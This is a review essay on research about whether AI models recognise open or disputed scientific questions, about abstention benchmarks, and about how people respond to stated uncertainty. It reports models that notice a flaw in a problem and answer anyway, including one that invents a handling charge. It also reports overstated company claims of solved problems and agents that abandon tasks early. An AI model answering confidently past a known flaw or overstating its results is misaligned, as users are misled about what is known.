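Models can do much better when someone asks them to look for disagreement. Superconductors are materials that conduct electricity without resistance, usually only when extremely cold. In 1986 physicists discovered copper-based materials, called cuprates, that superconduct at much higher temperatures than the established theory can explain. Physicists still disagree about how cuprates work.

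In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 mini to chart this dispute. They selected about 18,000 highly cited papers on superconductivity from 1950 to 2025 and had the model score each paper's support for each of nine rival mechanisms, from 0 ("not relevant") to 5 ("fully supportive"). About 5,400 papers supported at least one, and many gave some support to two or more.

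The resulting map shows that the field once largely favoured one explanation, in which vibrations of the crystal make electrons pair up. After the discovery of cuprates, support split among several mechanisms, many of which are still in contention. The balance of support also differs between families of materials. Cheng and colleagues report that much of this matches what specialists already knew, including the decline in support for one theory in recent decades.

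To see whether the map depended on their choices, they repeated the scoring on 50 random papers with different instructions, settings and models. The overall pattern held, and the largest differences were between models. But all the models came from OpenAI and could share the same mistakes. There are also no known correct scores to check against, and the researchers say even they couldn't fully agree on how to read the literature. The method measures how much published support each idea has, not whether it is true.

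Experts also did some of the hardest work, settling on the final list of nine mechanisms and supplying 25 worked examples. The study is good evidence that a model can sort papers into camps that experts have defined, but weaker evidence that an assistant would recognise the camps unaided or mention them to someone who asks how superconductors work.

*Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems in a way closer to ordinary use. A panel of specialists wrote 67 questions about cuprates and put them to six AI systems from late 2024. The specialists then graded the answers without knowing which system had written each one. Their criteria included whether an answer gave a balanced account where researchers disagree.

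The specialists were surprised by how competent the systems were, and noted that many answers acknowledged more than one view. They also found that the systems confused speculation with consensus and tended to write in an authoritative tone. Some answers cited early evidence about how electrons pair in certain cuprates without mentioning that later work had revised it. These systems are now old, and some of the specialists had already noticed improvements in newer ones when they wrote the paper.

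NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user provides, gave the most balanced answers. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the 1,726 experimental papers they loaded into it, but they had also told it to summarise the major points of view. A sixth system, which the team built, drew on the same papers and gave weaker written answers. The team attributes this to the system's simpler method of finding relevant passages, but the instruction to NotebookLM may also have contributed to the difference. The specialists thought NotebookLM occasionally overemphasised competing viewpoints, though they added that this could alert students and non-experts to how much in the field is unsettled.

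## Can a model tell when nobody knows the answer?

The specialists who graded answers about cuprates knew the field well enough to see when a system confused speculation with consensus. Most users don't, so they depend on the model to recognise an open question. Since 2023, researchers have tested this by collecting questions that have no answer and counting how often models decline to answer them. However, most of these questions are unanswerable for reasons other than a gap in human knowledge.

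### The first collections of unanswerable questions

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced SelfAware, a dataset that mixes ordinary questions with five categories of unanswerable ones. The table gives a shortened example of each category.

| Category | Example |
| --- | --- |
| No scientific consensus | Are we alone in the universe? |
| Imagination | What will be the fastest way to travel in 2050? |
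| Completely subjective | Would you rather go into space or explore the deep sea? |
| Too many variables | How long will $24 last someone who spends $3 or $5 a week? |
| Philosophical | How could God come from nothing? |

GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, scored 75.47% and people scored 84.93%. The score rewards flagging unanswerable questions and penalises flagging the others.

Known-Unknown Questions, the collection by Amayuelas and colleagues, appeared the same year. Its "unsolved problem" class includes the question of whether a physics theory can explain everything. The "future" class includes which stock will do best over the next ten years, and the "counterfactual" class includes what would have happened if the United States had lost its war of independence. One question with a false assumption is which city would host the next Olympics if Detroit hadn't won the vote. The questions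 about happiness and the weight of a watermelon are in the other two classes. GPT-4 scored 76.2%.

A program marked each reply by comparing it with a list of stock phrases that express uncertainty. A model could therefore get full marks for a vague disclaimer, without indicating whether nobody knew the answer or only the model didn't.

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) makes the more basic criticism that sorting SelfAware's questions takes reading comprehension, not self-knowledge, because the type of question reveals whether it has a definite answer. For example, a model can recognize that a question about transport in 2050 has no definite answer yet without knowing anything about transport.

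### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 datasets, including Known-Unknown Questions, into a test with more than 35,000 questions. They distinguished six situations in which a model should abstain:

- The answer is unknown. The question has no documented, commonly agreed answer, and more details wouldn't help.
- The question rests on a false premise.
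- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
- The answer depends on personal opinion or experience.
- The context lacks a key fact. Someone asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight.
- It isn't clear what the user wants to know.

Kirichenko and colleagues used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to classify whether each reply abstained. Its labels matched human judgments on 88% of a sample. The researchers defined abstention broadly, counting caveats and partial answers as well as admissions of ignorance.

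The models struggled in every situation except when questions had unknown answers. They performed almost perfectly on one set of such questions, from a test called BIG-Bench. On a set of medical questions with missing details, they almost never abstained when they should have.

This result shows that models seldom give a definite answer to a famous mystery, but it is weak evidence that they know what is unsolved in a narrower field. The BIG-Bench set has only 46 questions, by Amayuelas and colleagues' count, and had been public for years. The judge also gave "I'm not sure" the same credit as "physicists have no explanation yet".

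Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models solved more problems but abstained 24% less on average. Their reasoning often included doubts that their final answers left out. The researchers suspect the cause is training on problems with checkable answers, which rewards models for committing to an answer. The results for Tülu 3, whose developers published a version from each stage of training, fit this explanation. It generally got better at abstaining in the early stages, then worse after training on problems with checkable answers.

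Two models are a small sample, but *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) reports a similar result for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. When a robot's instructions called for abstention, the model abstained less at higher reasoning effort.

### Noticing a flaw and answering anyway

A model might answer an impossible question because it fails to detect the flaw, or because it detects the flaw but answers anyway. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, found many cases of the second. They gave five reasoning models maths problems that had been made unsolvable by deleting a condition or making it unrealistic. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, but they did so on only 17% to 54% of the unsolvable problems. One model added a $9.99 handling charge that wasn't in the problem to finish the calculation.

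The researchers then interrupted the models partway through their reasoning and asked why the problem was unanswerable. The models often gave the right reason, but the question had already revealed that the problem was unanswerable. The models' internal activity provides better evidence. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from this activity whether a problem was answerable, and by the end of the reasoning its accuracy was mostly above 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. So the activity does reflect something about the flaw. But a classifier can pick up a signal that the model doesn't use, so "err knowingly" may be too strong.

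Li and Gu (2026) found in *AbstentionOPSD* that when Qwen3-4B, a small model, wrote in its reasoning that a problem lacked a premise, it still answered more than 40% of the time. A two-sentence instruction to answer if possible and otherwise abstain raised its abstention on unanswerable questions from 47% to 75%, while its accuracy on answerable questions stayed at about 90%. Much of the failure therefore seems to occur after the model has identified the missing premise.

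The flaws are harder to spot in SOOHAK, a set of research-level problems written by 64 mathematicians (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Reviewers rejected some submissions because they contained contradictions, lacked an assumption or had no unique answer. The researchers kept 99 of these as a separate test and gave a model credit only if it identified the flaw.

| Model | Flaws identified, average of three attempts | Flaws identified at least once in three attempts | Hard valid problems solved |
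| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5 | 49.5% | 73.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 | 43.1% | 61.6% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.4% | 50.5% | 30.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.6% | 33.3% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7% | 5.1% | 8.0% |

No model found half of the flaws on average. But GLM-5 found nearly three-quarters of them at least once, so it often missed flaws that it was able to find. It was also one of the weaker models at solving the valid problems, which suggests that spotting flaws is partly a separate skill. The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems* adds that more computation helped models solve problems but didn't make them better at recognising flawed ones. Companies have since replaced most of these models, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

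### No valid answer and no known answer

A careful reader can find a contradiction in a flawed problem without knowing who has worked on it or when, but an open problem has no flaw to find.

A number is irrational if no fraction of whole numbers equals it. Roger Apéry proved in 1978 that the sum 1 + 1/2³ + 1/3³ + … is irrational. Whether 1 + 1/2⁵ + 1/3⁵ + … is irrational was still an open question at the start of 2026, but mathematicians have since answered it, according to *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026). The two questions differ only in the exponent, so a model can't tell from the wording which one was open, however well it reasons, and has to know what mathematicians have proved.

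Researchers still often group flawed questions with questions to which nobody has the answer. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) excludes questions whose meaning is unclear, but it puts questions with missing conditions or false premises in the same class as those to which nobody has the answer. A model's score on that class could rise because it got better at spotting missing conditions, even if it knew no more about the state of research.

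Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, tested whether eight recent models abstain more often when the right answer is missing from a multiple-choice question. The 194 questions covered the findings of Arctic studies, and all offered the option to abstain. One version included the right answer, and the other replaced it with a wrong one. When the right answer was present, abstention rates ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Removing it raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant only for Astra (11.1 points) and Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points).

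That small increase may be less bad than it looks, because a model that doesn't know what a study found can't notice that the finding is missing from the list. It makes sense for such a model to abstain both times, so Astra's high rate may come partly from not knowing the answers. The answer to every question is in a published paper, so the test measures the limits of a model's knowledge rather than the limits of human knowledge. All eight models used high reasoning effort, so the wide range also shows that extra reasoning doesn't always lead models to answer everything.

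### Why "open" is hard to establish

One paper can show that a question has an answer, but showing that it is open would require ruling out an answer in everything ever written, including work in other languages, work that uses other names for the question, and books that nobody has scanned. So although "this is open" is a claim about what everyone knows, in practice it means that somebody looked for an answer and didn't find one.

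The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists more than a thousand problems posed by Paul Erdős and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney put a problem marked open into ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician working at OpenAI, then used GPT-5 to find published solutions to nine more, and partial solutions to another eleven. An OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems, and deleted the post after Bloom objected. GPT-5's literature search was useful, but other people had solved the ten problems.

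Bloom warns on the site that a problem's open status "reflects the current belief of the owner of this website" and that he may have missed some papers. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a collection of case studies from OpenAI and several universities, interprets the label similarly, as meaning roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a solution and failed to find it. Such corrections had been made before. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems on the site went from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, some because somebody had rediscovered or verified an older solution.

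How much should a failed search count? Let *p* be the chance that a solution already exists in print, and *d* the chance that a search would find it if it does. After a search that finds nothing, the chance that a solution exists is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

If 10% of the problems listed as open have a published solution, and a search finds 70% of such solutions, a failed search lowers the chance that a listed problem has one from 10% to about 3%. If a hurried search finds only 20% of them, its failure lowers the chance to about 8% and is hardly worth reporting as evidence.

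Even experts can misjudge what is already known in their field. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that the model proved problem 281, and that the mathematician Terence Tao called the proof "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem. Soon afterwards, somebody noticed that an obscure theorem by Rogers reduced the problem to a result that Davenport and Erdős had proved in 1936. Erdős hadn't known of the theorem when he and Ronald Graham posed the problem in 1980. The model's proof was different, and nobody had combined the two older results before. But an assistant that called the problem "beyond current methods" at any time since 1980 would have been wrong.

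### Open, but how open?

OpenAI announced that Astra, a model it hadn't yet released, had produced ten results on problems that really had been open. Its press release stated that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". In August 2026, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, mathematicians objected that two of the most exciting results relied on recent work.

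One result disproved the idea that every group, a basic structure in algebra, has a property called soficity. The key step combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio, who studies group theory at Cambridge, argued that these papers show people weren't stuck on the problem. Another result improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can be packed in a space with very many dimensions. Steven Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, said the result used an argument from a paper he co-wrote in 2016, and accused OpenAI of plagiarism. OpenAI reworded its press release and said it would make small updates to its own paper.

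Whether or not Miller's charge is fair, the original wording conflated two claims: that nobody has solved the problem and that nobody has got any closer. The first can be true when the second is false. The second is also harder to check, because it requires judging which recent papers are relevant. A solution sounds more impressive after ten years without progress, so a company announcing one has a reason not to look too hard for earlier progress.

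### How quickly the label goes out of date

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. Books and papers written in the eighty years between still describe it as open.

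The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The obvious methods take about *n*² steps for *n* numbers, and computer scientists had long assumed that no method could lower the exponent. They used this assumption, called the 3SUM hypothesis, to argue that many other problems are hard too. In October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams disproved it in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, using a proof that an internal Anthropic model had produced. The new exponent is 1.9992, which would save only about 1% of the steps for a list of a million numbers, even with no other overhead. Small as the improvement is, it settles the question, so an assistant that still calls the hypothesis open is wrong.

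A model relying on its training data could easily get both 3SUM and Erdős's conjecture wrong. Yao and colleagues give June 2026 as the training cutoff for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, four months before the 3SUM result. Those models could have seen the news about Erdős's conjecture, but only in a few weeks of text, compared with decades of text describing it as unsolved. Kirichenko and colleagues treat unknown answers and outdated answers as separate situations, but "nobody has solved this" can be an outdated answer.

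Researchers who build tests out of open problems have the same trouble. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) selected 68 of the 652 problems that Bloom's site listed as open in August 2026. By the end of October, Epoch AI, which runs the test, reported that a single OpenAI release had solved many of them.

Yao and colleagues deal with this by claiming less about each problem's status. Their collection has 12,151 entries, mostly in mathematics, and they mark 46% of them "unassessed" because the source doesn't say whether the problem is currently open. Another 51% are "open", which means only that the source listed the problem as open on a stated date. When they rechecked an early version of their test, they found four "open" problems that somebody had solved in 2026, including the one about fifth powers. They also dropped two "solved" problems, because one answer was already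 in the literature and someone had refuted the other. So a model that believes every announcement will make the opposite mistake of treating some open problems as solved.

Searching the web helps a great deal. Yao and colleagues asked seven AI agents for computer-checked proofs of 40 recently solved problems. For Erdős problem 152, none of the 28 attempts without live web access succeeded, but 11 of the 14 with access did, each after opening the problem's page or its discussion thread. The researchers see this as retrieval rather than discovery, which is the right view for measuring mathematical ability, but retrieval is what someone needs to find out whether problem 152 is still open. However, few fields keep a list of problems like Bloom's.

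### Testing models on unsolved questions

*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can answer unsolved questions, not whether they decline to answer them. The researchers started with about three million unanswered questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They kept questions that were at least two years old and had many views and votes but no answers. Language models then removed questions that seemed vague, easy or a matter of opinion, and human reviewers chose the final 500.

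Unsolved questions have no answer key, so other models screen the replies. They check each reply for factual and logical errors, often several times, and can require a unanimous verdict. Nie and colleagues use this screening only to rule out wrong answers and leave it to people on a public website to confirm right ones. The best model's answers passed the screening on 15% of the questions, or about 75, and people have confirmed some of those answers. When someone solves a question, the researchers may replace it.

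Nie and colleagues use "unsolved" in a weaker sense than "open". They accept that some of their questions may have answers elsewhere, and they kept questions that experts had up to a 70% chance of solving, by a model's estimate. In one type of question, a user half remembers a science-fiction book and wants its title, which the book's author could presumably supply. An unanswered post with 2,000 views is some evidence that a question is hard, but not that nobody knows the answer.

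UQ and AbstentionBench also reward opposite behaviour. In UQ, a model gets no credit for pointing out that a question is unsolved. In AbstentionBench, a model that correctly solved a question marked "unknown" and gave the answer without a caveat would count as having failed to abstain. Neither test gives full credit to a model that explains that a question was open when it last checked and then offers its own answer.

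### A date, a search and an attempt

An assistant can make the claim that a problem is open much more reliable by saying when and where it looked. For an Erdős problem, it might report that it searched Bloom's site and recent preprints on 5 December 2026, found no solution, and found two papers that settle special cases. A reader can check that, and someone who reads it a year later will know to search again. If the assistant can't search, it can say when its training data ends. The date matters less in fields that move slowly. Surgeons have used general anaesthesia since 1846 without a full explanation of how it works, so a statement that none exists is unlikely to be out of date within a month.

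A model that stops working on a problem because it is open can miss a solution it is able to find. Some of the agents that Yao and colleagues tested stopped within minutes, although they had three hours. The researchers then kept resuming the session and telling the agents how much time was left. Without web access, this raised the number of problems Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved from none to three, out of 30 whose solutions it was unlikely to have seen in training. GPT-6.1 Sol went from two to four out of 15.

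Most attempts by AI models to solve open problems still fail. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems in FrontierMath Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem, and 14% of the 82 mathematics and theoretical physics problems in *OpenProblemBench* (2026). An answer a chatbot produces in a minute is probably worse. In mathematics, a proof checker can often catch the failures, but no program can check a proposed explanation of how anaesthetics remove consciousness. An assistant that offers one has to make clear that the idea is its own and that nobody has tested it.

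## What happens when people are told what is not known?

A model that detects an open question still has to show the user that it is open. Scientists and journalists have long worried that people will trust them less if they admit ignorance. Researchers have tested this in dozens of experiments, mostly with news articles rather than chatbots.

In most of these experiments, researchers tell people about some doubt over a claim, such as that a number could be a bit off, a study was small, or some experts reject a finding. People still get an answer, for example that unemployment fell by 116,000, give or take 99,000. Few researchers have told people that a whole question is open, such as how anaesthetics remove consciousness. This is a bigger admission because it leaves people without an answer.

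### Ranges and vague words

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), or a sentence explaining that there was some uncertainty and the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

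Trust in the number averaged 4.52 out of 7 among people who saw only the estimate, 4.31 among those who saw the range, and 3.51 among those who read the sentence. The drop from 4.52 to 4.31 could be due to chance. The table shows the combined results of the four online experiments, in standard deviations.

| Effect on | Adding a range | Adding a verbal statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
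| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The fifth experiment ran on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Adding a range around the 3.9% rate made the figure seem slightly more uncertain, but didn't clearly change readers' trust in it, the statisticians or the journalist. Calling the rate "an estimated 3.9%" had no clear effect.

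van der Bles and colleagues recommend giving a number with a range. But the comparison isn't quite fair to words, because the two versions conveyed different amounts of doubt. The range showed that the unemployment figure was probably right to within about 5%, while "somewhat higher or lower" could mean almost anything. People who think a number is shakier should trust it less. A more exact sentence, such as "the true figure is very probably within 5% of this", might have done as well as the range.

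People didn't learn much from the ranges about how uncertain the number was either. When the researchers halved or doubled the width of the range, people found the number about equally uncertain. They may have had no idea whether a margin of 71,000 people either way was large.

An assistant can't express an open question as a numerical range, which is the format that reduces trust the least. It has to use words, but they needn't be vague. "Nobody has explained how these changes make the patient unconscious" is much more specific than "there is some uncertainty about how anaesthetics work".

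### Why disagreement does more harm

*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covered 68 experiments with nearly 39,000 participants. Gustafson and Rice separated four things a message might disclose: a range or probability, a known gap in knowledge, disagreement among experts or studies, and the general possibility that scientific conclusions will change. They counted an effect as negative if people believed the message less, found it less credible or became less willing to follow its advice.

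Most of the negative effects came from disagreement, which never had a positive effect overall. Gustafson and Rice report only positive effects or none for ranges and probabilities, although their table includes work on chemical hazards in which a range raised trust but lowered perceived expertise. Results for known gaps were mixed, with positive effects in six publications and negative effects in seven. One publication reported both.

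One explanation is that people average experts' opinions. Suppose an expert puts a drug's chance of working at 80%, with a range of 70% to 90%. The range leaves the best guess at 80%. If a second expert puts the chance at 20%, the average falls to 50%. Disagreement is therefore evidence against the claim, while a range only shows how precise the claim is. Gustafson and Rice also cite evidence that people dislike conflict more than ambiguity. Disagreement may also reduce trust because at least one expert must be wrong and a layperson can't tell which.

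Averaging becomes a problem when a message gives both sides equal space. If nine experts say 80% and one says 20%, the average is 74%, but a reader who hears from one expert on each side may settle on 50%. The psychologist Derek Koehler tested this in 2016 by telling people how many economists took each side of an issue. People who also read a comment from each side thought the economists were more divided than people who saw only the numbers did.

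However, if experts really are divided, a reader who becomes less sure of one side's claim is better informed. Becoming less sure is harmful only if the claim was well supported.

A more recent analysis, *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025), pooled effect sizes from 43 articles instead of counting significant results, and found smaller differences between the types of uncertainty. Disagreement made people's attitudes slightly less favourable, by 0.12 standard deviations. Ranges and similar information had about the same effect (0.15), but that estimate rests on only three results. Neither clearly affected credibility. Admitting the limits of knowledge, which is the closest of the three to naming an open question, raised credibility by 0.09 standard deviations. That tiny gain would move an average rating from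 the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

Gustafson and Rice (2019), in *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics*, directly tested the effect of telling people about a known gap, using a national sample of 2,247 Americans. Some of their articles about scientific findings included a clause such as "although much remains unknown and more research is still needed". The clause had no significant effect on what people believed, how credible they found the article or what they intended to do. This is reassuring, but readers may have skipped over such a stock phrase, which doesn't name anything that is unknown.

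### Scientists who admit limits

Trust in a scientist and belief in the scientist's findings can move in different directions. *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists* (Koetke, Schumann and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 2,034 people. In the second study, people read about a researcher working on treatments for long COVID. In one version, a colleague praised her for admitting when she didn't yet know something, and in another for asserting what she knew. Trust averaged 6.43 out of 7 for the humble version, 5.62 for the assertive one and 6.17 for a neutral one.

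So the assertive description clearly reduced trust in her, but the humble one didn't clearly increase it. In the third study, about a psychologist, the humble description did produce more trust than the neutral one. Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer (2021), in *No harm in being self-corrective*, also found that researchers who criticised their own work seemed more trustworthy than those who didn't, largely because people lowered their opinion of researchers who showed no self-criticism.

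In the studies of the long COVID researcher and the psychologist, other people described the scientist's character. In Koetke and colleagues' last study, 679 people instead read an interview in which a scientist discussed the benefits of taking a break from social media. Depending on the version, the scientist showed personal humility, for instance by describing a change of mind, or talked about the limits of the methods or of the results.

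| Interview | Trust in the scientist | Belief in the research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 6.05 | 5.39 |
| Personal humility | 6.17 | 5.32 |
| Limits of the methods | 6.15 | 5.02 |
| Limits of the results | 6.28 | 4.89 |

The differences in trust could be due to chance, but belief in the research fell by about half a standard deviation when the scientist discussed the limits of the results. Koetke and colleagues describe this as a backfire, but it could equally be a sensible response to learning that a study has weaknesses. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know how much belief the evidence justified and whether readers ended up closer to that level or further from it.

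### Misreading "very likely"

Besides its confidence labels, the IPCC has a scale of words for probability, on which "very likely" means at least 90%. David Budescu and colleagues tested how people in 24 countries interpret these words (*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, 2014). In every country, people took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numbers next to the words brought their interpretations closer to the intended meanings.

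When an assistant adds "very likely" to a claim that deserves 95% confidence, readers may think the claim is less settled than it is. An answer that doesn't show where knowledge ends encourages the opposite error, which is overconfidence.

Models also have trouble choosing the right words for likelihood and uncertainty. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models simulated predictions about events such as floods and cancer. The models chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and another for how uncertain the prediction was. They usually chose the same phrase when asked again, but didn't reliably use stronger phrases for higher numbers. They did worse at describing uncertainty than likelihood, and giving them the exact figures didn't solve the problem. Most of the models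 were small, although the researchers also tested GPT-5.4.

An error can occur when the model picks a word and again when the user reads it. "Nobody knows" avoids some of these errors because it isn't a point on a probability scale.

### Trusting an AI's answers too much

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and world history, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which users don't normally see. The 301 participants saw only the question and the model's response, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

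The researchers used two measures. For *calibration error*, they sorted the answers into groups by confidence, found the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averaged the gaps:

error = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of answers in group *m*, and *N* is the total number of answers. *Discrimination* is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

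| | Model's own confidence | People, default explanations | People, matched wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5: calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| GPT-3.5: discrimination | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2: calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| PaLM 2: discrimination | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o: calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-4o: discrimination | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

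When people read the models' default explanations, they overestimated how often the answers were right and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal probabilities separated the two much better, but little of that information reached the user.

The researchers' choice of questions probably exaggerates how much people overestimated the models' accuracy. They picked similar numbers of questions from each level of model confidence, which gave participants more hard questions than usual. GPT-4o got 85% of a large set of trivia questions right but only 63% of those in the experiment. A person who expected 85% would have been about right in general but looked overconfident in the experiment. But PaLM 2 did about equally well on both sets. Harder questions also don't explain why people were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

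In a second round of experiments, the models' explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The researchers also varied the length. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. People's confidence closely followed the wording. It also rose with length, although the extra text didn't help them spot wrong answers. Their discrimination between right and wrong answers was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

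The last column of the table shows simulated results for wording that matched the model's confidence. No group of participants saw only matched wording, so the researchers kept just the ratings where the wording happened to fit. They also chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that gave the best results on the same data, which makes the method look better than it is. Still, when they averaged GPT-3.5's results over all the cut-offs they tried, people did better than with the default explanations.

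Matched wording didn't help people answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. They accepted the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. They could tell when to doubt the model but didn't have better answers of their own. That is less of a problem with an open question, where there is no established answer and suspending judgment is the right response.

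Telling a model to sound unsure can also produce bogus reasons for doubt. For example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together then have the same velocity. But when the researchers asked it to explain why it wasn't sure, it suggested that the carts might be moving in different directions.

### "I'm not sure" or "it's not clear"

Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested two ways for an AI to express doubt in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024). They had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the AI less often and gave more accurate answers, apparently because they accepted fewer of its mistakes. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

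This is mildly discouraging, because "it's not clear" is closer to what an assistant would write about an open question. But the medical questions had known answers, so the phrase expressed the AI's own doubt impersonally. It also left out who was unsure, and "doctors don't know" might have a stronger effect.

Later researchers have tried showing people which parts of an answer are doubtful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers by GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. Each of the other groups saw either a score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading over the words the model was least sure of.

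The shading made people agree with the AI more. The two kinds of score made people less confident in their own answers but didn't raise agreement. People who saw the diagram did fewer web searches and opened fewer links to check what they had read. No display reliably improved accuracy.

Each group had only about 48 people, so these results need repeating. The displays also looked very different, so the diagram itself may have mattered more than the level of detail. One possible explanation is that people treated the scores as a check someone had already done for them. If so, an assistant that marks one open question might make the rest of the answer look more settled than it is.

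Everyday conversations contain many such cues at once. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can raise trust even when they support an answer only weakly. An assistant might therefore admit a gap but undo the effect by including many links. It is hard to tell from chat records how often this happens, because they show what users typed next but not what they believed. *U-Lens* (2026) adds that users have to find the uncertainty in a long answer before they can respond to it.

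### Does naming a gap make people curious?

In *The Psychology of Curiosity* (1994), the economist George Loewenstein proposed that people become curious when they notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. The gap feels unpleasant, a little like hunger, so they look for information to close it. On this *information-gap theory*, people need some knowledge of a subject before they can be curious about it, because otherwise they can't see what is missing.

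For *The Wick in the Candle of Learning* (2009), Min Jeong Kang and colleagues asked people trivia questions and had them rate how curious they were about each answer and how confident they were that they knew it. Curiosity was highest when people were moderately confident and lower when they had no idea or were nearly certain.

An answer that doesn't show what is unknown may therefore end curiosity early, because readers may think a question is settled when it is still open. Telling them it is open could make them curious again. But people in a trivia experiment expect to see the answer in a moment, and nobody can give readers the answer to an open question. The theory doesn't clearly predict whether readers who learn that a question is open would ask more questions or lose interest.

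The experiments on humble scientists give some indirect evidence. Koetke and colleagues had people read about a climate scientist who studied plant-rich diets, then offered them information about switching to one. Of those who read a description of her as humble, 36% accepted, compared with 21% of those who read a description of her as arrogant. There was no neutral version, so the arrogance may have put people off rather than the humility drawing them in. The social media study did have a neutral version, and the odds of asking for more information were 18% to 35% lower after the interviews that showed humility or admitted limits, though these differences could all be due to chance. Altenmüller and colleagues found that people said they were more willing to engage further with science after self-criticism, but the study did not measure whether they did.

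None of these results concerns curiosity about the unknown itself. A person who asks for diet tips wants to act on the scientist's findings rather than hear about questions she hasn't answered.

### Doubt as a product

Some people have reason to want the public to think a question is open. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how tobacco companies paid for research and publicity that kept the link between smoking and cancer looking unsettled. A 1969 tobacco industry memo stated, "Doubt is our product." The companies benefited as long as the debate seemed to continue, even if they never won it. Oreskes and Conway trace similar campaigns over acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming, some of them involving the same few scientists.

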